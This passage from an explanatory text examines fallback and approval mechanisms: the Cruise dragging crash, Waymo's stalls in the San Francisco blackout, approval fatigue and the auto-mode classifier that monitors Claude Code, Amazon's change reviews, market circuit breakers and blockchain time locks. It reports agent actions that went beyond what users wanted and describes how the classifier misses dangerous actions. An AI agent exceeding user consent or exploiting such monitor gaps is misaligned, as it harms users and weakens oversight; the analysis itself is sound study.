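| 5.8 | A spinning wheel triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet if the software had not detected the wheel spin, which it treated as a fault in the car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineers found that the software moved the car because it was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

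The taxi's software braked because it could not rule out that the object ahead was a person. That uncertainty was also a reason to stay put, but the taxi moved off again after about a twentieth of a second. Suppose that dragging someone counts as a loss of 1,000, and that blocking a lane while somebody checks the cameras counts as 10. By the threshold formula, the taxi should then pull over only if it is at least 99% sure that nobody is trapped.

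Koopman argues that a robotaxi should wait briefly for remote help after any collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, so the delay might have been short, although they would have needed time to understand what they saw. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving because its stranded taxis had been heavily criticised for blocking traffic. Such blocking was a real problem, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from the city of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency services. Stopping and pulling over can each do harm, so a fallback needs its own checks.

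Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. Cruise said that a taxi with the update would have remained stationary in this crash, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) with which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation. Cruise had ceased operations by then.

### A guarantee about a model

The proof behind a shield shows that the machine will stay safe if the world behaves as the model assumes. Engineers can measure how well brakes work and add a margin, but it is much harder to guarantee that the model contains everything that matters. If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian, a shield that relies on them will let the car drive through the spot where she is standing, because its calculations, though correct, assume an empty road.

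Bloomfield and Rushby see no fully satisfactory solution for self-driving cars. A guard can use simple sensors and conventional software that engineers can verify, but its responses will be crude. For example, the main system may recognise a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an unknown obstacle and brakes hard. Such a guard also won't protect against every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but not at all against side collisions at junctions. A guard with learned perception could respond earlier and more gently, but nobody knows how to verify it to the necessary standard.

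They suggest combining a learned safety system, which has its own perception, with a verified emergency brake. The learned system could change lanes early to avoid an unknown object, so the brake would rarely have to act. Because the learned system would share some blind spots with the main controller, the argument for very high reliability would still rest on the brake. Separate perception systems will also sometimes disagree, which can cause false alarms. The main controller also has to take the safety systems into account when planning, for instance by giving up a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the brake.

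Simple guards work best where checking the safety rule takes little perception. A drone that must stay inside a permitted area needs only a conventional navigation system to check its position and a conventional guidance system to turn it back. Designers can sometimes change a harder task so that it needs less perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated perception if it ran on an isolated track instead of a shared road.

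## Waiting for human approval

If a simple guard cannot judge an action well enough and nobody can verify a more capable one, a designer can make the system ask a person. An approval gate works as follows:

1. The system chooses an action but does not carry it out.
2. It sends a request to someone with the authority to approve the action.
3. It waits for an answer.
4. If the person agrees, the system acts. If the person refuses, it drops the action or proposes a different one.

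The gate sits outside the program that proposes the action, so it works whether or not that program is inclined to defer to people.

A system that needs human approval does nothing until a person answers, whereas a supervised system acts unless a person intervenes. The test car in Tempe kept driving unless its supervisor took over, so her inattention left the software in charge. At an approval gate, an absent reviewer holds up every action, good or bad. Some gates have a time limit, after which the system either gives up or goes ahead. If it goes ahead, the reviewer can still object before the deadline, but the system no longer needs approval to act. The better default depends on the state in which the system waits, since a program can wait all weekend to delete a file but a car can't wait halfway across a junction.

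Let q be the proportion of proposed actions that are mistakes, c the proportion of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, and r the proportion of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. F is again the loss from a needless action and M the loss from a missed one. If W is the cost of one review, including the delay, the gate is worth having when

qcF > (1 − q)rM + W.

For example, 1% of a program's proposed deletions might be mistakes, and the reviewer might catch 80% of the mistakes and wrongly refuse 5% of the other deletions. With F = 1,000 and M = 10, the gate prevents an average loss of 8 per request, while wrong refusals add an average loss of about 0.5. The gate is therefore worthwhile if the review itself adds a loss of less than about 7.5. If the reviewer caught only 14% of the mistakes, this limit would be about 0.9. Queues raise W and tired reviewers lower c, so a gate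 that was worthwhile at first can stop being so as requests increase.

### Requiring two people

The two-person rule allows an action only if two people consent. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, and banks apply it to vaults and large payments. It protects against dishonesty as well as error, because a corrupt employee needs an accomplice. The rule is 2-out-of-2 voting with people as the channels, so it makes wrong approvals rarer and wrong refusals more common. It works well against errors only if the second person checks independently. Someone may sign a form because a colleague already has, when the colleague signed expecting someone else to check it.

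The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces or voices. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of software that searches media archives for particular public figures. Under Article 14(5), reproduced in the Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

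According to the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this rule exists because an incorrect match can seriously harm someone. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Requiring them to check the match separately should discourage one from copying the other, but two colleagues comparing the same pair of photographs can still be misled by the same resemblance.

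The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so F is especially high. Delay can also be harmful, for instance if a suspect is about to leave a station, which may be why legislators allowed the exception.

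For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires supervision instead of approval. The people in charge must be able to disregard the system's output, halt it in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Article 14(5) does not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then fall under the Act only if their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

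### How queues form

A second reviewer doubles the work, and even a single reviewer can fall behind. Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive per hour and μ the number that one desk can answer. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from sending a request to receiving the answer is

1/(μ − λ).

For a desk that can answer 60 requests an hour, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Mean time to an answer | Share of time the desk is idle |
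|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 50% |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 17% |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 2% |

An 18% increase in requests, from 50 an hour to 59, makes the wait ten times as long. Requests arrive irregularly, so the desk is sometimes idle and sometimes has several waiting. Idle time doesn't carry over, and at 59 requests an hour there is almost none left for catching up. An organisation that treats idle reviewer time as waste and cuts it to almost nothing should expect very long waits.

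The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that answer times vary widely, and that both rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. If every request took exactly one minute to answer, the mean time at 59 requests an hour would be about 30 minutes instead of 60.

The queue keeps growing when more than 60 requests arrive an hour. If 90 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, and after two hours a new request has 60 ahead of it. When arrivals fall back to 50 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour, so clearing it takes another six hours, three times as long as the surge that caused it.

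More reviewers help, especially if they share one queue. If two such desks shared a queue of 100 requests an hour, each request would take about 3.3 minutes on average, compared with 6 minutes if each desk had its own queue and received 50 requests an hour. Sending fewer requests can help even more. If a filter removed half of the 59 requests an hour, the mean time at a single desk would fall from an hour to about two minutes. Reviewers can also speed up by reading less carefully, which shortens the queue but lowers c.

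The most dangerous assumption is that requests arrive independently, because one event can trigger requests from every machine in a fleet at the same time. A staff that is more than large enough on an ordinary day may then be far too small.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the city, designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts, then takes a turn. In some cases, the car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed, and stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo (2026), in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, says that remote workers usually answer promptly.

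Waymo introduced its human approval checks out of caution when its service was new. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they had worked well in smaller outages. During a larger outage, the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out while traffic built up around them.

The company's filing and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), together give this timeline:

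| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation where the outage began and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests begin to rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | City dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
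| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | City receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

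Waymo says that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest, including some cars parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo also says that not all the stops were at dark signals, since congestion, other drivers' behaviour and ordinary road conditions can also hold up a car. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, over three-quarters of the crossings would have happened without one of these stops.

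Many of the 96% of cars that "drove on" may have done so after a remote worker answered, because the regulator's definition covers only stops in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo replies that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. More importantly, the figure does not include how long the cars waited, so a car that blocked a junction for three minutes and one that blocked it for 50 would both count as having driven on. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for its fleet, according to SFCTA. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how close the remote desk normally is to its limit.

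The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were higher, because its staff put their ordinary duties ahead of record-keeping. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

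Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo provides for them, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than usual that day, and dispatchers were needed to answer them. Dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025.

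Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers both to its cars and on the hotline. The blackout had therefore stopped cars and slowed the response to calls about moving them, which is another common-cause failure. But the surge does not explain the case of the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the requests began to rise sharply.

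"Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," a Waymo representative said at the hearing, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. An internal alert now detects sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let staff respond sooner than they did in December, when it took almost an hour from the start of the surge to suspend service. Waymo has also since given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

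Marking a region without power is better than making cars proceed more readily everywhere, because it tells them why a signal may be dark. A single dark signal might be a camera error, but one in a district without electricity is almost certainly real. The remaining danger is that the junction is unusual in some other way. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that no longer requests confirmation has to recognise that itself.

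San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require driverless car companies to write emergency plans, consult the city about them and test them in exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. The queueing formula supports being stricter with larger fleets. If a company doubles both its fleet and its remote staff, service on ordinary days will be at least as good, but a blackout will still cause a surge in requests to the staff, and twice as many cars will be on the road.

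### Approval fatigue

Remote workers who answer quickly may not be looking closely. After many harmless requests, people tend to approve the next one without paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%.

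A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could also have happened because the agent proposed better commands or because its users changed. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they do think about some requests. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

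Users' changes to their settings are stronger evidence that the requests had become a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without permission, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. Plant operators do much the same when they bypass a safety system that trips too often.

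Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did programming work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead.

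The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have helped very little. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

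Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even at the start they approved roughly five in six. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, or not understood the commands. They also had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. But people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

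Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. Its account of the experiment also leaves out how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%.

The earlier article fills part of that gap for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of the harmless ones, but it also clears some dangerous ones. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17%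 after both.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier's decision. The same precaution could help human reviewers, because a confident justification makes it easier to approve a request without checking.

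Some of those 52 cases were discovered because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch dangerous commands. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Data from real use agree with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because another AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also arranged for two outside firms to test auto mode against deliberate attacks, but neither measured how well people review actions.

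A classifier can also make human approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who reads them all and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones must read about 7,400 requests for each one stopped. A classifier that catches 89% and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless commands would flag five or six commands in total for each dangerous one it caught. Someone who reviewed only those would have good reason to pay attention, but would never see the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed. These figures come from different sets of commands, so the real ratio could be quite different.

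Claude Code relies on human approval even less. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm only leads to another attempt. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

### Amazon's "controlled friction"

Software companies also use approval gates for their own engineers' changes. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site.

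Press reports disagree with Amazon about why it did this and what the new rules were. According to the Financial Times, a briefing for an internal meeting linked a series of failures to changes made with the help of generative AI, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Rogelberg (2026) cites the newspaper's description of the meeting as mandatory, while Amazon told Roytburg that it was a routine weekly review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

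Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the failures involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than they should have.

Business Insider separately reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before putting it into service. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes the reset as a temporary measure while the company built longer-term safeguards. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true, because a rule covering every change to a critical system does not specifically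 target AI tools. Amazon has acknowledged adding one approval gate, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, after an earlier interruption at its cloud business.

AI tools could easily overload a gate that requires senior engineers to approve changes. If a team's senior engineers can review ten changes a day and receive eight, the simple queueing formula gives a mean time of half a day from submission to the end of review. If AI tools help the team write 9.5 changes a day, the mean rises to two days. The reviewers will then be under pressure to approve changes more quickly, even though there are more to check and the people who submitted them may understand them less well.

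More reviewers might not have prevented the failure that Amazon describes. A colleague who checked the engineer's plan against the same outdated wiki would have found nothing wrong. Someone who knew the system well might have noticed the error, but a limit on how much of the website a single change can affect would have reduced the damage even if every reviewer had approved the change.

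## Fixed waiting periods in markets and blockchains

Unlike an approval gate, a fixed waiting period ends at a set time even if nobody has reviewed the situation. Its length does not depend on the evidence, so it is cruder than CUSUM and other evidence-based delays, which end once the readings are clear. Designers accept this where they distrust whatever would otherwise end the wait. Prices in a market panic may reflect little except fear, and people voting on how to use other people's money may be trying to steal it.

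### Trading halts

Stock exchanges stop trading after steep price falls, under rules called circuit breakers. The United States introduced them in 1988, after share prices fell more than 20% in one day in October 1987, to give investors time to find out what was happening. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares the danger to a bank run, because holders may sell mainly for fear that others will sell first.

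The current American rules, which NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out, depend on how far the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Length of halt | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 am to 3:25 pm |
| 13% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 am to 3:25 pm |
| 20% | Rest of the day | Any time |

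The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so if prices keep falling after the 7% halt, trading continues until the index is down 13%. During a halt, traders can cancel orders and enter new ones. The exchange then reopens each stock with an auction that sets a single price for the waiting orders.

A separate rule covers individual stocks. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), it works like this:

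1. A central system averages the prices of the past five minutes' trades to get a reference price.
2. It sets a band around that price. The band is 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands, and some bands double near the end of the day.
3. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds.
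4. If the orders at the limit neither trade nor disappear in that time, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

A large company's shares with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. The band moves with the reference price, so the shares can still lose 20% over an afternoon, but not in one jump. The 15-second wait is a useful confirmation delay. Stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, so about 89% of limit states ended within seconds without a pause.

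AsiaOne's *Round-the-clock trading looms, bringing headaches and opportunities* (2026) reported that exchanges would begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved overnight price bands of 20% for most stocks, from 9 pm to 4 am, with no automatic pause. An exchange may still halt a stock at its discretion, but the halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session. A five-minute pause would achieve little at 2 am, when few people are available to trade. Waiting until morning brings in more buyers and sellers.

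### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after one Shanghai index had lost more than 40% the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

Both halts occurred on the first day of trading under the rule, 4 January, and again three days later. The only earlier use of the American breaker, on 27 October 1997, had gone much the same way. The table combines times from SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, DW and Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*:

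| Date | First halt began | Length of first halt | Trading time before the market closed for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997, US | 2:36 pm | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 4 January 2016, China | 1:12 pm | 15 minutes | 6 or 7 minutes |
| 7 January 2016, China | about 9:42 am | 15 minutes | 1 minute |

On 7 January, Chinese investors could trade for less than 15 minutes. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day. It said the negative effects were outweighing the positive ones, according to FinanceAsia's *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness*.

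The two Chinese thresholds were so close together that the first halt served as a warning. Anyone who still wanted to sell knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. Analysts quoted by SHINE thought the breaker was only partly to blame, since Chinese shares had already been under pressure for weeks.

### The magnet effect

Traders have long suspected that a circuit breaker pulls prices towards its threshold because people hurry to sell before it halts trading. They call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and Wang showed how it can arise even if nobody panics.

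Their model has two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast a company's value will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by how much of the wealth each group owns. If the optimists think a share is worth $100, the pessimists think it is worth $90, and the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is about $98.

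This arrangement fails when the market closes. Optimists who have borrowed can normally sell shares as the price falls, so they can always repay. They cannot sell while the market is closed, and bad news during that time could bankrupt them. They therefore have to repay their loans before the closure by selling shares to the pessimists, who will hold shares instead of loans only if the price matches their own valuation. As a result, the share price is $90 at the moment of closure, although nothing about the company has changed.

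As the price nears the threshold, investors see that a closure is more likely, so the optimists start reducing their loans early and the price begins to fall towards the pessimists' valuation. Bad news then lowers the price both directly and by making a closure more likely. This raises volatility and makes the price more likely to hit the threshold within a given time than it would be without a breaker. This increase in probability is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price approaches, but it disappears very close to the threshold, where the price would almost certainly cross anyway.

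The researchers were surprised to find that the effect is larger when the pessimists own less of the wealth. In the example, if they owned 80%, the price would start at $92 and could fall only $2. If they owned 20%, it could fall $8. A threatened halt may therefore cause the most disturbance in a confident market, with few doubters and a lot of borrowing.

The model also implies that a regulator who relies on prices from before the breaker existed may set the threshold too close to ordinary market movements. Counting how often the market fell by 5% in that period would underestimate how often a breaker set at 5% will operate, because the breaker's existence changes how people trade.

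The 2017 model leaves out panic, poor information and every other market fault that a halt is supposed to cure, so its circuit breaker was almost certain to look bad. Even so, the breaker mechanically makes very large price swings within a day rarer, which could spare some borrowers from forced sales. A revised version, which Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) published with Hao Xing, is more favorable to circuit breakers. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker leaves investors worse off overall when they trade mainly to share risk, but it can leave them better off when they trade mainly on irrational speculation.

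### Evidence from real markets

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a study of what happens as the market approaches a market-wide halt, since halts themselves are too rare to study statistically. The data covered trading from 2013 to 2020 in a contract that follows the S&P 500. As the index came closer to the nearest threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises.

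This fits the model but is weaker evidence than it seems, because an index nears a 7% loss only on very bad days, when volatility and trading volume would rise even without a circuit breaker. The acceleration near the threshold is harder to explain by bad days alone, though a worsening crisis might also produce it.

The American breaker halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, each time after the market fell 7%. Hui Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the same halts and concluded that they had helped relieve the pressure, according to its statement on DerivSource. The federation is not neutral, because it represents the exchanges that run the breakers, and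 Chen's remark is not a measurement of what would have happened without the halts.

None of the four halts in 2020 led to a second one at 13%, six percentage points past the first threshold. In 1997 and in China, where only two or three points separated the thresholds, the market went on to close every time. Seven halts in three very different crises cannot prove much, and a distant threshold is harder to reach even without a magnet effect. But they do suggest that the gap between thresholds matters at least as much as the length of the pause. American regulators widened the thresholds considerably after 1997, and the SEC made the present rules permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

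Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that are naturally more volatile, such as China's, and would prefer halts that respond to direct signs of disorder. A 7% fall is only a proxy for panic, because prices also fall that far when the news justifies it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a mathematical model in which a halt that depends on volatility instead of price has weaker side effects. The idea seems promising, but traders can watch volatility too, and nobody has tried it in a crisis like that of 2020.

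### Time locks on blockchains

A stock exchange that makes a mistake can cancel trades or change its rules overnight. Some financial services instead run as programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. These programs hold deposits, make loans and pay interest automatically. Often only a vote by the owners of a program's governance tokens can change it, and the program itself carries out whatever they approve.

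This is convenient for a thief who can win a vote. Many such programs therefore have a time lock, which works like this:

1. Someone submits the new code as a proposal.
2. Token holders vote on it.
3. If it passes, the program puts it in a public queue, where anybody can read it.
4. When the wait is over, the change takes effect.

Because the time lock does not check the code, it helps only if somebody reads the proposal during the wait and can then act, for example by persuading others to cancel it or by withdrawing their own money. In the approval formula, the wait has a catch rate c, just as a reviewer does, and c is zero if nobody reads the proposal.

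### Compound and Beanstalk

Compound is a lending program that rewards its users with tokens called COMP. At the end of September 2021, a routine update, Proposal 62, changed how it divided these rewards between lenders and borrowers. A bug in the update let some users claim far too many tokens. Within hours they had taken about 168,000, worth roughly $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Users' deposits were not in danger.

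The developers soon knew what was wrong but had no quick way to stop the payments. Every change needed two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day time lock, according to BeInCrypto. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound had added this process to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the founding company out of the main decisions. The faulty update had gone through the same process without anyone catching the bug, and the process now delayed the fix.

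In the meantime, somebody triggered a function that moved another $68.8 million of tokens from a reserve into the part of the program that was paying them out, as Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* describes. This nearly doubled the amount at risk, to about $150 million. By 3 October users had taken more than $110 million but returned enough to reduce the net loss to about $74 million, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed, But Two-Day Wait Remains*.

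The repair, Proposal 64, passed by 1,037,107 votes to none. Compound says it took effect on 8 October, while press reports suggest a day later. The time lock added only two days of delay to the five taken by the review and the vote.

The program Beanstalk issued a currency meant to stay at one dollar. According to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*, ordinary proposals had to wait seven days, but an emergency function could carry out a proposal after 24 hours if about two-thirds of the votes supported it.

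In April 2022 an attacker deposited enough to submit a proposal that would hand over the assets of the Beanstalk Farms program, then waited a day. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower receives and repays it within a single blockchain transaction. LancerShield puts the loan at about $1 billion. In that one transaction the attacker turned the loan into voting power, approved the proposal, emptied the program and repaid the lenders. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that two days later the project was offering the attacker a $1.8 million bounty to return 90% of the money.

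| | Compound | Beanstalk |
|---|---|---|
| What the code did | Paid out too many reward tokens | Handed the program's assets to an attacker |
| Wait that applied | About seven days, with no faster route | 24 hours, by the emergency route |
| Effect of the wait | Held up a repair that no voter opposed | Ended before the decisive votes existed |
| Loss | About $74 million after early returns | About $182 million |

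The timing of Beanstalk's 24-hour wait mattered more than its length. The wait came before the vote, when the proposal was visible but had almost no support, so anyone who noticed it could reasonably have expected it to fail. The theft followed the vote instantly. A day's delay between the vote and the proposal's execution would at least have let everyone see that a hostile proposal had passed.

Counting votes from a record of token holdings made before voting opened would also have helped, because tokens borrowed for a single transaction cannot appear in an earlier record. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, programs that count current holdings instead are open to this attack. Beanstalk had paid for a security audit, but the auditor said afterwards that the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed that account, according to Blockworks'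 *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

Both programs treated a pause and a change to the code as the same kind of action. An emergency power that could only suspend payments would have let Compound stop them most of a week sooner. Beanstalk's attacker could have used the same power to shut the program down for a while, but not to take its funds.

### What a wait is worth

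In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained when waiting is worthwhile, using the example of whether to develop wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds now cannot undo the damage if the land turns out to be valuable in its wild state. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone who does not mind risk should therefore hold the irreversible choice to a higher standard than its expected benefits suggest. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

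Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), showing that a profitable project can still be worth postponing. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773 in today's money, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

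Waiting has option value when an action is hard to reverse and useful information arrives during the wait. Blockchain payments are almost impossible to reverse, as Beanstalk showed when it appealed to its thief to return the funds. Whether useful information arrives depends on people reading the proposals during the wait.

Suppose a proposed change has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, and reviewers would catch and cancel a bad change 80% of the time during a two-day wait. The wait prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $0.8 million. If each day of delay costs $0.1 million in missed improvements, the wait is worth a net $0.6 million.

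A longer wait adds less and less. If reviewers catch the same proportion of the remaining faults each day, the figures are:

| Days of waiting | Chance of catching a fault | Expected loss prevented | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | $0.55 million | $0.1 million | $0.45 million |
| 2 | 80% | $0.80 million | $0.2 million | $0.60 million |
| 3 | 91% | $0.91 million | $0.3 million | $0.61 million |
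| 4 | 96% | $0.96 million | $0.4 million | $0.56 million |
| 7 | 99.6% | $1.00 million | $0.7 million | $0.30 million |

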